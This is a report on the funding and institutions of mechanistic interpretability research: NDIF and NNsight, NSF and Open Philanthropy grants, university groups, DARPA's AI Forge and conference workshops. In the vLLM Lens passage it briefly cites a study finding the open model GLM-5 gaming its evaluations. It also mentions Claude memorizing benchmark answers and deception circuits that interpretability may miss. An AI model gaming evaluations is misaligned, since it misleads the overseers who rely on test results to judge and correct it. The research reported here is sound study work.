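The interpretability market that now looks independent of effective altruism grew partly out of Anthropic's decision to make the research central to its work. Tallinn and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic when it was new and had little to sell. The company then supported Olah's team for years before interpretability had customers, and later invested in Goodfire. Without those early investors, Anthropic might have found other money, as startups with well-known founders often do, but nobody can show that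 it would have made interpretability so central.

Although the effective altruism movement helped Anthropic in the past, the company no longer needs the movement's donors, and money may now be flowing the other way. The movement's charities are planning around Anthropic's share price, which moved by more than $30 in the first three days of trading. At the $83 offer price, the fund, the employees' pledges and the matching gifts would be worth about $136 billion, $20 billion less than TechCrunch had estimated on the first day.

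## The National Deep Inference Fabric

Goodfire and the large AI companies can pay for the computers needed to study very large models, but most university researchers can't. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), run by a team at Northeastern University, lets them experiment on the internals of large open-weight models for free over the internet. The US government's National Science Foundation awarded $9 million for it. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) supported several of its designers, including its director, David Bau, so NDIF is mainly but not purely a public project.

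### Why researchers study weaker models

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the system, begins by examining which models interpretability researchers study. The team took the 411 works cited in a recent survey of the field and removed surveys, tutorials, papers from before 2019, and papers with no experiments on open-weight transformers, which left 184. For each remaining paper, they looked up the largest studied model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects such as law and medicine. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%.

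Among papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40%, although much better open-weight models existed by then. In 2019–20, the median open-weight model released was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the research papers, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large.

Some of the scores are estimates, because older models often had no published MMLU result, so the team gave them the score of a model of similar size. The count also stops in 2024, although the NDIF team still used it in *NDIF*, a 2026 conference poster for neuroscientists. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues accept that part of the gap reflects an earlier shortage of capable open models, and suggest that engineering obstacles may explain some of the rest. Researchers also have scientific reasons to choose small models. Olsson and colleagues, for example, had causal evidence in small transformers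 but mostly correlational evidence in large ones. The survey shows that the gap exists, but not how much of it would close if everyone had access to large models.

Commercial services don't help, because their interfaces accept and return text without showing the activations in between. Bau explained in Northeastern University's *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to ‘democratize’ artificial intelligence* (2024) that companies run their models for efficiency, and that exposing the computation would slow them down. Companies also want to keep their weights secret. Free software such as vLLM can serve an open-weight model to many people at once, but its standard interface also hides the internals.

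An ordinary supercomputer gives researchers full control, but they have to do a lot of engineering first. At the usual precision each parameter takes two bytes, so a model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of memory. Holding it would take 14 GPUs, the chips that run large models, even with 80 gigabytes each. The researcher must divide the model among those chips, load it, and adapt the experiment to the divided version. Supercomputing centres also assign whole machines to one user at a time. An intervention may take a fraction of a second, as NDIF's *The Fabric* points out, so an expensive machine would spend most of its time loading the model or sitting idle while the researcher thinks of the next experiment.

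### How an experiment reaches the model

NDIF keeps one copy of each model running and lets many people send experiments to it. Users write the experiments with NNsight, a free software library that extends PyTorch, the most widely used toolkit for neural networks. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe a design in which an experiment has five stages.

1. **Write.** The researcher names the parts of the model to read or change, in a marked block of code. The researcher's own computer needs only an outline of the model, which gives the shape of each set of weights but not the weights themselves.
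2. **Record.** NNsight does not carry out these instructions immediately. It records them as an intervention graph, a diagram of the operations and the order in which they depend on one another.
3. **Send.** When the block ends, NNsight turns the graph into text and sends it to NDIF.
4. **Run.** NDIF passes the graph to the model, which is already in memory and may be spread over many GPUs. As the model processes the input, the server carries out the researcher's operations at the points the graph specifies.
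5. **Return.** The server sends back the values that the researcher marked to be saved and deletes the rest.

A laptop is enough for all of this. The researcher can also develop an experiment on a small model at home, then add `remote=True` to run nearly the same code on a large one.

The mathematics of the intervention graph is fairly simple. A model's computation is a graph C = (V, A, E). V is the set of values, such as activations. A is the set of operations, such as multiplying by a matrix. E is the set of arrows, which run from a value to an operation that uses it or from an operation to the value it produces. An edit by the researcher is a small graph of the same kind, C′ = (V′, A′, E′). Two kinds of arrow attach it to the model:

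- A **getter** runs from a value in the model to an operation in the edit, so the set of getters is G ⊆ V × A′. It lets the edit read the value.
- A **setter** runs from a value in the edit to an operation in the model, so the set of setters is S ⊆ V′ × A. It makes the model continue from the edited value.

The graph must contain no cycles, so an edit can't read a value that depends on what the same edit writes. Formally, for each getter (v, a′) and setter (v′, a) in an edit, there must be no path along the arrows from a to v, or from v′ to a′. For example, a researcher can't copy the output of layer 20 into layer 5 in a single run, because each would have to be computed before the other. The researcher would have to save the output during one run and insert it during a second. NNsight can send both runs as a single request, which avoids downloading the saved value and uploading it again.

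### Three neurons in Llama

The paper's main example uses Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, and the prompt "The truth is the". The target is the MLP block in layer 16 (the seventeenth layer, because the code counts from zero). The block's last step multiplies the activations of its neurons by a matrix to produce the block's output. Just before that step, the researcher sets neurons 394, 5490 and 8929 to 10 at the last token position:

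`mlp.input[:, -1, neurons] = 10`

The colon selects every prompt in the batch, −1 selects the last token, and `neurons` is the list of three numbers. A getter reads the neurons' activations, an operation replaces three of them with 10, and a setter passes the altered activations to the matrix multiplication. The edit obeys the rule because the neurons' activations do not depend on the later multiplication. A second line saves the model's final output. It has a getter but no setter, so it can read a value that the edit has affected.

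Switching on the three neurons reverses the meaning of the model's answer, for example from "truth" to "lie". The example is meant to show that an intervention needs little code, here three lines compared with six in ordinary PyTorch. Finding out what these neurons do in general would take many more prompts and a comparison with the effect of setting other neurons to 10.

A second example is activation patching. The researcher asks the model which city the Colosseum is in and, in a separate prompt, which city the Louvre is in. Copying the layer-5 activations for "Colosseum" into the same place in the Louvre run changes the answer from Paris to Rome. Researchers can also use NNsight to train probes on a remote model, or to calculate how sensitive its output is to each activation.

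The graph helps people share a model safely. Anthropic had a similar internal system, called Garçon, by 2021. Garçon ran any code a researcher wrote, so two researchers could not safely use the same copy of a model. NDIF applies each person's operations during that person's run and leaves the shared model unchanged for the next person.

The software has changed since the paper. In an April 2026 guide, NNsight's developers describe running the researcher's code in a separate thread that pauses when it needs an activation and resumes once the model has computed it. This suggests that newer versions rely less on a graph recorded in advance. Researchers still write much the same code, and NNsight's June 2026 package page still uses `remote=True`.

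### When remote experiments are faster

To measure the benefit of sharing, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues ran activation patching on eight models from Meta's OPT family, with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They ran it first on their own supercomputer node and then through NDIF. The table gives the average times in seconds for five of the models.

| Parameters | Own node: set-up | Own node: run | NDIF: set-up | NDIF: run |
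|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| 1.3 billion | 1.24 | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| 2.7 billion | 1.87 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| 13 billion | 5.97 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| 66 billion | 23.70 | 1.89 | 0.42 | 2.74 |

The team concludes that NDIF is faster for models with about 3 billion parameters or more. But in total set-up and running time, NDIF was already ahead at 1.3 billion parameters and about level at 350 million. Its whole advantage comes from not having to load the model. The run itself was slower through NDIF at every size, because messages have to travel between the researcher and the server.

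The advantage also shrinks if the researcher loads a model once and runs many experiments. For the 66-billion-parameter model, NDIF saved about 23.3 seconds of set-up but took 0.85 seconds longer per run, so a researcher with their own node would catch up after about 27 runs. NDIF is therefore most useful to people without their own node, for whom the speed comparison hardly matters.

The team also compared NDIF with Petals, a system in which volunteers each run a few layers of a large model on their own computers. The two were about equally fast at producing the model's ordinary output. NDIF was much faster for interventions, because Petals has to send the activations to the researcher's computer to be changed and then sent back, whereas NDIF makes the change on the server and returns only the final measurement. Both systems had the same single GPU and a connection of about 60 megabytes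 per second. A faster connection would presumably have narrowed the difference.

In a test with up to 100 simulated users sharing one model, the typical waiting time rose roughly in proportion to the number of users, because the server handled requests one at a time. The team planned to process several requests in one pass through the model.

NDIF now has competition from tools for researchers who have GPUs. *vLLM Lens*, an April 2026 forum post, presents a tool that ran 8 to 44 times faster than existing alternatives on a single GPU in its developers' tests. They expected a planned version of NNsight to catch up. The tool is less flexible but can spread a model over many machines. Its developers wanted it for work on very large models, and cite a study that found GLM-5, an open model with 750 billion parameters, gaming its evaluations.

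### Hardware, models and users in 2026

NDIF's home page, *Cracking open AI's black box*, listed its hardware in June 2026 as one machine with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs and six machines with four A40s each, or 32 GPUs in all. The GPUs are part of Delta, a computing system at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois. The original plan relied on DeltaAI, a newer system that shares storage with Delta and has 608 GH200 chips, according to NCSA. NDIF is small by comparison, but it doesn't need to be large to serve people whose experiments last a second or two.

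The home page featured four language models. It marked the versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters as "hot", which normally means loaded and ready. It marked the 405-billion-parameter version and DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion, as "warm", which normally means the system can load them quickly on request. Memory probably explains the difference. The eight H200s have about 1.1 terabytes in total, and the largest Llama needs about 0.8 terabytes at the usual precision, so the two biggest models would not fit in memory together.

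Users can also request other models. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* gives an image generator and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B as examples. It also offers checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. Researchers can use them to study how a mechanism such as an induction head develops.

NDIF's models are still well behind the best. The newest of the four on its home page, DeepSeek R1, came out in January 2025. NDIF offers only open-weight models, so it can't include Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's main models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that a company could run the same system on its own computers and let outsiders send in experiments without handing over the weights. This seems technically possible, but the company would have to decide how much its models' activations might reveal to competitors. OpenAI's arrangement with Goodfire gives selected specialists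 this kind of access, which is far narrower than a service open to any university.

NDIF offers free computing to researchers and teachers who work in the United States or have a collaborator there. Anyone can download NNsight and run it on their own machines. A group in Germany has tested a European counterpart at a university computing centre in Erlangen. Its report, *eDIF* (2025), thanks Bau and NDIF's outreach manager, Emma Bortz, for technical advice. Other countries could set up similar services if they paid for the computers.

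NDIF reports more than 1,200 members on its Discord server and users at more than 100 universities and laboratories, but neither figure shows how many people regularly run experiments on it. The number of resulting papers is also uncertain. NDIF advertises more than 110 papers that used NDIF or NNsight on its home page, but a copy of its research list saved in April 2026 had only 32. Part of the difference may be papers by researchers who ran NNsight on their own hardware. If so, the larger number measures the influence of NNsight, and the smaller one is closer to the number of papers that the public computers made possible.

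Users of the facility don't have to care about AI risk. The 2026 poster invites neuroscientists to treat language models as brain substitutes in which they can record every neuron. It mentions research on how models represent several languages, process sentences and reason about what people believe. Workbench, a web application, lets people run experiments without writing code, which could bring in linguists or social scientists who would never train a sparse autoencoder. This is good evidence that the effective altruism movement does not control which questions researchers use NDIF to study, although many users may still choose questions that the movement first made popular.

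### What the federal award pays for

Northeastern announced the $9 million award on 2 May 2024. The entry *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models* on HigherGov, a website that tracks US government spending, lists the award number as 2408455 and the term as 1 May 2024 to 30 April 2028. The money funds the computing service, the NNsight library and a national training programme. For the training, NDIF develops online modules, course materials and workshops with a network of 63 universities and colleges.

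NSF committed the money in stages. It initially obligated, or legally committed itself to pay, $1,609,400. By 12 August 2025, when HigherGov last updated its entry, the total had reached $6,191,643. This was 69% of the award with about a third of the four years gone, so NSF was not falling behind. About $2.8 million remained uncommitted, though NSF may have committed more since.

The public pays more for NDIF than the amount of the award. The award goes to Northeastern, with no planned payments to other institutions, while the computers belong to NCSA, which NSF funds separately. NDIF also uses the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a programme through which federal agencies and companies give researchers computing time, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*. At commercial prices, running 32 GPUs all year would be worth a substantial amount on top of the award.

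NSF's stated reasons for the award overlap with those of effective altruists but are broader. Its director at the time, Sethuraman Panchanathan, said that chatbots had changed society's relationship with AI, but that nobody fully understood how they worked. NSF also expected the project to benefit medicine and the humanities, and to train a workforce skilled in AI. Eleni Miltsakaki, who managed the award, said it would help researchers explore what makes language models safe and secure, and linked it to President Biden's executive order on AI.

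President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. In 2026 NSF presented NDIF as part of a programme that supports American leadership in AI and his administration's AI Action Plan. NDIF kept its funding under both descriptions, which suggests that its support does not depend on one party's view of AI safety. The facility still relies on the federal budget, and its award ends in 2028.

All 11 members of NDIF's external advisory board for 2025 work at universities or their computing centres, and none represents a grantmaker or an AI company. The members include Sarah Wiegreffe, co-author of the history *Mechanistic?*.

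### Open Philanthropy's grants to Bau's laboratory

Bau had money from effective altruists before the NSF award. Open Philanthropy first supported his research in April 2022, and in November 2022 it gave a further $562,128 over two years. The November grant raises the total of the research grants counted so far from about $3.5 million to about $4.0 million. The $116,072 grant of September 2023 paid for a postdoctoral position for Sam Marks, and the grant of $1,095,017 followed in 2024. These three grants come to $1.77 million, about a fifth of NSF's award for NDIF. That figure excludes the April 2022 grant because its amount isn't in Open Philanthropy's summary of the November 2022 grant.

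*NNsight and NDIF* acknowledges support from both sources. NSF supported the system as a whole, and Open Philanthropy supported six of the paper's 20 authors: Bau, Marks, Eric Todd, Koyena Pal, Arnab Sen Sharma and Nikhil Prakash. Can Rager had a grant from one of Manifund's regrantors, so seven authors had money from effective-altruist or borderline funders. Aaron Mueller had a Zuckerman fellowship, which comes from outside the movement. The paper names no separate funder for its two lead authors, Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman and Alexander Loftus. It also credits Callum McDougall, later of the DeepMind team, with an NNsight tutorial for ARENA.

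The simplest way to compare the two funders is by year.

| | NSF award 2408455 | Open Philanthropy's 2024 grant |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $9,000,000 | $1,095,017 |
| Length | Four years | Two years |
| Average per year | $2,250,000 | About $547,500 |
| Purpose | A computing service, software and training for the whole country | Research on language models in Bau's laboratory |

NSF's award is worth about four times as much per year as Open Philanthropy's grant. It pays for the National Deep Inference Fabric, which hundreds of people outside the laboratory can use, and for a team of software engineers. Universities often struggle to fund such engineers because their work produces few papers. Open Philanthropy's grant supports the laboratory's own research. Its published description doesn't divide the money between salaries, equipment and other costs, but the acknowledgements suggest that much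 of it supported individual researchers.

A ratio of four to one does not mean that effective altruists were responsible for a fifth of NDIF, because the grants had different purposes. Someone Open Philanthropy supported may have spent only a few weeks of the year on NNsight and the rest on other research. The ratio also leaves out the value of NCSA's computers, Northeastern's own contribution and any other grants the laboratory holds.

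Open Philanthropy began supporting Bau two years before NSF did, and the early money may have helped the laboratory build the record that won the federal award. Northeastern University's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI* lists six earlier papers related to the project. Bau is an author of all six, and at least one of the other researchers whom Open Philanthropy later supported is an author of five. If the early grants made some of those papers possible, the movement's contribution is larger than the annual figures show.

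The case for the older academic tradition is equally good. Yonatan Belinkov, the NLP researcher who complained that newcomers ignored existing work, is an author of four of the six papers, including ROME, the 2022 study of editing facts in a language model. By 2017, five years before his first Open Philanthropy grant, Bau was already studying what individual neurons in image networks detect. NSF also had its own reasons to pay for shared equipment, as it does in other sciences. No one can say whether Bau would have won the award without the earlier grants, but he did not need the movement to interest him in the subject.

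If Coefficient Giving stopped supporting the laboratory, NDIF's engineers, computers and workshops would still have federal funding until April 2028. Bau would have to find about $550,000 a year elsewhere or take on fewer students and postdoctoral researchers, and the facility might lose some of the people who invent new uses for it. Losing the NSF award would be worse, because a grant the size of Open Philanthropy's would replace less than a quarter of it, and the team would probably have to cut engineers or training. NNsight would remain free to download, but researchers without their own GPUs could no longer use it on the largest models unless someone else paid to run the service.

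## University groups and their public funding

Bau's laboratory is one of many university groups that study model internals. Some began in language or vision research and were publishing on the subject before effective altruists took it up, while others came to it from AI safety. Universities, governments, foundations, companies and effective-altruist funders all help pay for this work. It is hard to tell how much each contributes, because papers often name no funder and a government programme can include private money. Open Philanthropy, for example, put $5 million into an AI safety programme run by NSF.

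### Groups that began with language

Yonatan Belinkov, one of the NLP researchers who complained that newcomers ignored earlier work, leads a group at the Technion in Israel. Belinkov's early work was on machine translation. Barez and colleagues count a 2017 study by Belinkov and others, on what translation models learn about word structure, among the papers that popularised probing. In 2019 many of the same researchers published a way to identify and control important neurons in translation models, so they were already intervening on model internals.

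The group has recently studied whether AI agents can do this kind of work. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it six circuits that other researchers had already found and explained. One circuit consists of 18 attention heads in the language model GPT-2 Small. These heads help the model continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The agent had to work out what each head does.

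It worked in rounds. In each round it studied its latest results, wrote down three to five hypotheses and chose the next experiments, until it was ready to give a final answer. It could see which tokens a head attends to, and it could use activation patching. It also had a tool called the logit lens, which estimates what the model would predict if it stopped at a given layer:

p = softmax(W_U LN(h))

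Here h is the list of numbers at one token position after that layer. LN rescales the list, W_U turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If "Mary" suddenly became likely after layer 9, for instance, a researcher would look in that layer for the heads that caused the change.

Claude then grouped the heads that seemed to do the same job, and OpenAI's GPT-5 judged whether the explanations matched the published ones. The agent did fairly well, although it usually fell short of a perfect match. But Claude did about as well when the researchers gave it a fixed set of results and asked for an explanation in one go, so letting the agent choose its own experiments had gained little.

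Haklay and colleagues then found problems with the test itself. Some of the published explanations look wrong or incomplete. Earlier researchers had described one attention head in Pythia-160M as attending to the token just before the current one, but in a sample of 150 texts that token received the most attention only 42% of the time. Claude also seemed to have memorized the published answer for at least one circuit, and could guess others from superficial clues. An agent can therefore score well without discovering anything. The team proposes a different test that needs no published answer. It checks whether components the agent describes similarly are interchangeable in the model.

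Doubts about explanations extend beyond one attention head. Barez and colleagues cite small networks trained on mathematical groups, for which later teams twice found earlier explanations incomplete. Academics can publish such checks, which would earn a company very little.

The Technion study also suggests that the two communities have partly merged. Its version of activation patching comes from the 2020 NLP papers, and the logit lens comes from the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist. The agent ran its experiments with TransformerLens, a software library by Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom. All eight authors were at universities in Israel and the Boston area. One of them, Nikhil Prakash, had received Open Philanthropy support for earlier work on NDIF.

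Mor Geva's group at Tel Aviv University also grew out of language research. In 2025 it published PISCES, a method for removing a concept from a model, with Fazl Barez of Oxford as a co-author. The method uses the fact that an MLP block's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one for each neuron.

1. The researchers pass each vector through the autoencoder. Suppose v₁ activates neither of the two unwanted features, and v₂ activates one of them.
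2. They leave v₁ as it is.
3. They rebuild v₂ from its features, but reverse the sign of the unwanted one.

In this idealised case, the block can no longer write the unwanted concept into the model's activations, whatever the input. The edit permanently changes the weights, so unlike steering, it doesn't have to be repeated every time the model runs. In a real model the method can fail without warning, because particular prompts may still bring out some of the knowledge. It also relies on the autoencoder having found the right features, one of the difficulties that led the DeepMind team to look for simpler tools.

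At Stanford, the linguist Christopher Potts and his students and colleagues have worked on causal explanations of language models since before most people called such work "mechanistic". Atticus Geiger, whose 2020 paper helped introduce activation patching, studied there. In 2024, Potts, Aryaman Arora and Dan Jurafsky published CausalGym, a benchmark for testing interpretability methods on linguistic tasks.

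Arora and another Stanford student, Zhengxuan Wu, then worked with the two founders of Transluce on a paper for the 2026 ICML conference. They argue that language models' circuits are sparse when described in terms of individual neurons, so fairly few neurons can account for a behaviour. Goodfire's researchers made a similar case for neurons that autumn. The idea therefore has support from people with no stake in Goodfire, although the ICML paper came from a nonprofit laboratory as well as a university.

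### Groups from vision, visualisation and AI safety

Antonio Torralba's group at MIT came from computer vision. In 2017 Torralba, Bau and others published a method for measuring what individual neurons in image networks detect. In 2024 Torralba, the language researcher Jacob Andreas and others published an early interpretability agent for vision models. According to Haklay and colleagues, this work showed that such an agent could design experiments itself and use the results to refine its hypotheses. Torralba and Andreas also co-wrote the Technion study, which found that it is hard to tell whether an agent like this has succeeded.

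Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, at Harvard, became known for their work in data visualisation. In 2021 they and several colleagues published *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, which showed that a neuron in BERT, a widely used language model, can seem to represent one simple concept in one collection of texts and a different concept in another. Researchers who look at only one collection may therefore be misled. Wattenberg and Viégas's work on the internal workings of language models predates the $1 million Open Philanthropy grant that now supports it.

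Barez's group at Oxford is the clearest case of a university group whose main interest is safety. The group published its research agenda for automated interpretability in January 2026 through the university's AI Governance Initiative. Barez also works for Martian, the company that sells a model router. The group led the 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, which concludes that much of the field has relied on the largely untested assumption that understanding models makes them safer.

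In the survey, Barez and colleagues warn in particular against false confidence. A team that finds no circuit for deception may have missed the part of the model that contains it. Sparse autoencoders create a similar problem. An autoencoder can reproduce a model's activations accurately without computing them the way the model does, so a circuit missing from the autoencoder's version may still exist in the model. Barez and colleagues therefore want researchers to state how much of the model they examined and to test its behaviour as well. For example, they would have a team report that it found no deception circuit among the 10% of connections that seemed to matter most, rather than claim that none exists.

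The university-led survey paper also asks funders to estimate how much safety a large investment in the field would buy compared with other uses of the money. Effective altruists choose between causes in this way, and the paper uses their method as a reason for caution about a field they helped to popularise.

### What papers reveal about their funding

Acknowledgements give only a patchy record of who funds the research. The table lists the funders named in three large collaborations, chosen because each had authors from many institutions. A sample this small and selective can only illustrate the variety of funders.

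| Paper | Led from | Funders named | Kind of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues | Northeastern University | NSF, Open Philanthropy, a Manifund regrantor, a Zuckerman fellowship | Public, effective-altruist, borderline, other foundation |
| Sharkey and colleagues | Apollo Research | Schmidt Sciences | Other foundation |
| Barez and colleagues | University of Oxford | None | Unknown |

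The third paper acknowledges seven people, including Neel Nanda, for comments and discussions. Salaries and stipends from Oxford, Martian and the authors' other employers presumably funded the work. Universities rarely appear in acknowledgements even though they usually pay their professors, so any count based on acknowledgements will understate their share of the funding.

Schmidt Sciences, a foundation outside the effective altruism movement, paid for the second paper and commented on it at several stages. Apollo Research, an AI safety nonprofit, wrote the review on the foundation's behalf to set out what the field should work on next. A year later the foundation issued its own call for interpretability proposals. Because the review combined the views of 29 people, the foundation can't be said to have dictated the agenda, but Open Philanthropy is clearly not the only funder able to shape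 one.

Companies also contribute on a smaller scale. The startup Mace AI is funding a doctoral student at the University of Virginia's Aikyam Lab to study interpretability, safety and related subjects, according to UVA School of Data Science's *As AI Agents Advance, New Fellowship Backs UVA Safety Research*. Other companies share staff with universities. Belinda Li, who co-wrote the Oxford-led survey, lists both MIT and Anthropic as affiliations.

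Many university groups also need computing time, which can cost as much as staff. Barez and colleagues note that training a transcoder that spans several layers can take thousands of GPU-hours for a model with 9 billion parameters, and the largest models have far more parameters. NDIF lets academics run experiments on large models, and Gemma Scope gives them autoencoders that Google has already trained. A professor can therefore depend heavily on a government or a company without receiving a grant from it.

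### Open Philanthropy's money inside a government programme

A public grant may also include a private donor's money. In 2023 NSF began a programme to help universities find ways of guaranteeing that machine-learning systems are safe. The call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes the programme as a partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant for NSF to pass on to research projects.

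NSF then announced $10.9 million for 11 projects. If all of Open Philanthropy's grant went to those projects, it made up 46% of their funding. The true share may be lower, because the programme had at least two rounds, according to the workshop report *Science of Safe AI* (2025).

None of the 11 project summaries mentions interpretability. A Princeton team planned to monitor robots and step in when they behaved dangerously. Researchers at the University of Virginia planned to search for rare situations that make self-driving software fail, and a group from Virginia Tech and Berkeley planned to study power systems. A Harvard project on generative AI was the closest in subject to interpretability, but it aimed for mathematical guarantees about a system's behavior.

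So effective-altruist money entered a federal science programme, but there is little sign that it reached mechanistic interpretability by this route. NSF's $9 million award for NDIF was separate. The partnership still makes funders harder to count, because a scientist with one of these grants could credit only NSF in a paper, leaving readers unaware that a private donor had supplied part of the money. The two funders also complemented each other, since Open Philanthropy relied on NSF's programme to find and manage the projects, and its money let NSF support more of them.

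### AI Forge and the call for interpretability research

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan made interpretability a federal research priority. It asked DARPA, the US military's research agency, to lead a programme on interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attack), and to work with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI. DARPA (2026) cites this instruction in a report on the resulting programme, AI Forge.

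The report came out on 1 June 2026, about ten months after the plan. To write it, the organisers consulted AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) explains that they agreed on 15 research challenges for university-led teams. The stated reason for public funding is that companies neglect some problems that matter for national security because solving them has no immediate commercial use.

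GovSignals' *About AI Forge* describes how universities get funding through the programme, whose website GovSignals runs. A nonprofit called Riverside Research invites proposals. A council then picks some of the teams to present their ideas at a "Pitch Day" and chooses the winners, who have 12 months to do the research. In the first cycle, each project could cost up to $1.5 million, including salaries and overheads but not computing, which teams estimate separately. The $1.5 million limit is three times the yearly average of Open Philanthropy's grant to Wattenberg and Viégas.

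Several rules limit who can benefit.

- Each university may submit only one proposal per cycle, on one challenge. A large university with several interpretability laboratories must choose between them, and may prefer a proposal on control or robustness.
- Only US universities and military academies may take part, which rules out the Technion, Tel Aviv and Oxford.
- Project leaders and co-leaders must be US citizens or permanent residents. Other foreign researchers may join a team, but they need approval before it presents its proposal.
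- Teams should release their results under a licence that lets others reuse them freely.

The last rule is good for the field because anyone could build on the research, including groups not allowed to apply. The one-year limit is less helpful because a doctorate takes several years, so a professor who hires a student for an AI Forge project will need another source of money to keep that student.

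GovSignals lists 129 participating institutions, including Harvard, MIT and Northeastern but not Stanford. It lists no active projects or published results. The programme is good evidence that the US government wants interpretability research, but not yet that the government has paid for much of it.

It is also unclear how much of the research would be mechanistic. DARPA's description covers anything that makes an AI system's behaviour, decisions and effects understandable to people, so a team could apply without studying a model's internals. The second cycle is narrower. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine challenges in four areas, including two in interpretability: predicting failures as they emerge and establishing what caused them. Intervening on model internals is an obvious way to look for those causes.

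Effective altruists neither pay for AI Forge nor choose its projects, as far as the published rules show, but they may have influenced its subject. Interpretability was one of the four research directions in Open Philanthropy's 2021 call for proposals, and four years later it was one of three in the Action Plan. But by then Google, Anthropic and many academics had also argued for it, and soldiers have their own reasons to want to know why a system might fail. The organisers evidently expected to find suitable researchers in the AI safety community, since their call to universities, *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, also appeared on LessWrong.

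### Two lists of authors

The field's two recent large reviews seem to show universities taking over from safety organisations. The table counts anyone with a university affiliation as a university author, even if they also work elsewhere.

| Affiliation | Sharkey and colleagues, January 2025 | Barez and colleagues, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| University | 9 | 18 |
| Company only | 7 | 6 |
| Nonprofit or other research organisation only | 13 | 3 |
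| Total | 29 | 27 |

University authors made up 31% of the first group and 67% of the second, a difference that mostly reflects who organised each paper. Apollo Research led the first and supplied six of its authors. Oxford led the second and supplied seven, while Martian supplied six, counting Barez, who also works there. Only Stella Biderman, of the nonprofit EleutherAI, and Mor Geva are on both lists. Because both groups were invited and they overlap so little, comparing them can't show how the membership of the whole field changed in under two years.

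An affiliation also doesn't show who funds someone's research. Of the nine university authors in the first group, at least three (Wattenberg, Bau and Eric Todd) have had support from Open Philanthropy. Max Tegmark lists MIT as an affiliation but not the Future of Life Institute. Geiger is listed under an independent research group, although he came from Stanford and the same academic tradition as many of the professors.

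Affiliations are an equally poor guide to motives. In the review from a safety nonprofit, Sharkey and colleagues present the field as a way to reach scientific and engineering goals, with safety as one concern among several. They ask what biologists could learn from a model that predicts the structure of proteins, and what we might learn about minds in general from artificial ones. The university-led survey, by contrast, has "AI Safety" in its title and describes safety as one of the defining challenges of the age. One of its senior advisers, Yoshua Bengio, is a professor at the Université de Montréal who also works at LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build safe AI.

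The second list shows that a university-led team can now bring together enough specialists to survey the whole field with few authors from safety nonprofits. But it would take each author's funding history to determine how many of those specialists would have had the time or the students to do their research without effective-altruist grants, and acknowledgements record only part of that history.

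## The ICML and NeurIPS workshops

Until 2023, mechanistic interpretability researchers mostly shared their work on forums and in private meetings. Since 2024, ICML and NeurIPS, two of the leading machine-learning conferences, have hosted a workshop on the subject three times. Submissions rose from 143 at the first workshop to 801 at the third, but the growth is hard to interpret because AI systems seem to have written many of the newer papers. The conferences decide whether the workshop takes place, although several of its organisers work for AI safety groups or have had grants from effective-altruist funders.

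### How a conference chooses a workshop

A workshop is a short meeting on one subject held alongside a larger conference, often just after it. A group of researchers arranges speakers and sends the conference a proposal. If the conference accepts it, the group calls for papers, finds reviewers and decides which papers to include.

ICML accepted 44 of the 247 workshop proposals it received for 2026, or 18%. It had received about 150 the year before. Neu and Paquette (2026) explain in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* that they made the whole selection themselves, without outside reviewers. They first rejected proposals with unconfirmed speakers, an unworkable schedule or a subject of little interest to ICML's audience, which left about 70. They then compared proposals on similar subjects and settled the list over several video calls. They admit that some decisions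 reflected their own scientific taste. At least 60 proposals had a version of "agentic AI" in the title, and they accepted only a handful. They also considered whether to let the same organisers run a workshop again or give a new group a chance, so a popular workshop isn't guaranteed a place the next year.

NeurIPS involves more people. NeurIPS (2025) appoints reviewers to write assessments, and its workshop chairs then decide by consensus, without simply adding up scores.

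Papers submitted to a workshop are much more likely to be accepted than proposals to hold one. In 2024 the organisers of the mechanistic interpretability workshop accepted 93 of 143 papers, or 65%. The main conference accepted 27.5% of papers that year, according to ICML's *Fact Sheet* (2024). The workshop's reviewing was double-blind, so authors and reviewers did not know each other's names. The workshop was non-archival, so accepted papers did not count as formally published and could still be submitted to a journal or a main conference.

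The field's place on the programme shows that the conference chairs thought the subject worth a day and trusted the organisers to run it. The chairs did not assess whether the methods work. The place is still valuable because it gives the field a wider audience. More than 9,000 people attended ICML in 2024, in person or online, and anyone registered for the workshops could join this one. Many of them had probably never read the Alignment Forum.

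### The three editions

Neel Nanda, who helped organise the first workshop, called it a "lagging indicator" of the field's growing legitimacy. That seems right, since researchers had already been publishing work on model internals at academic conferences for years.

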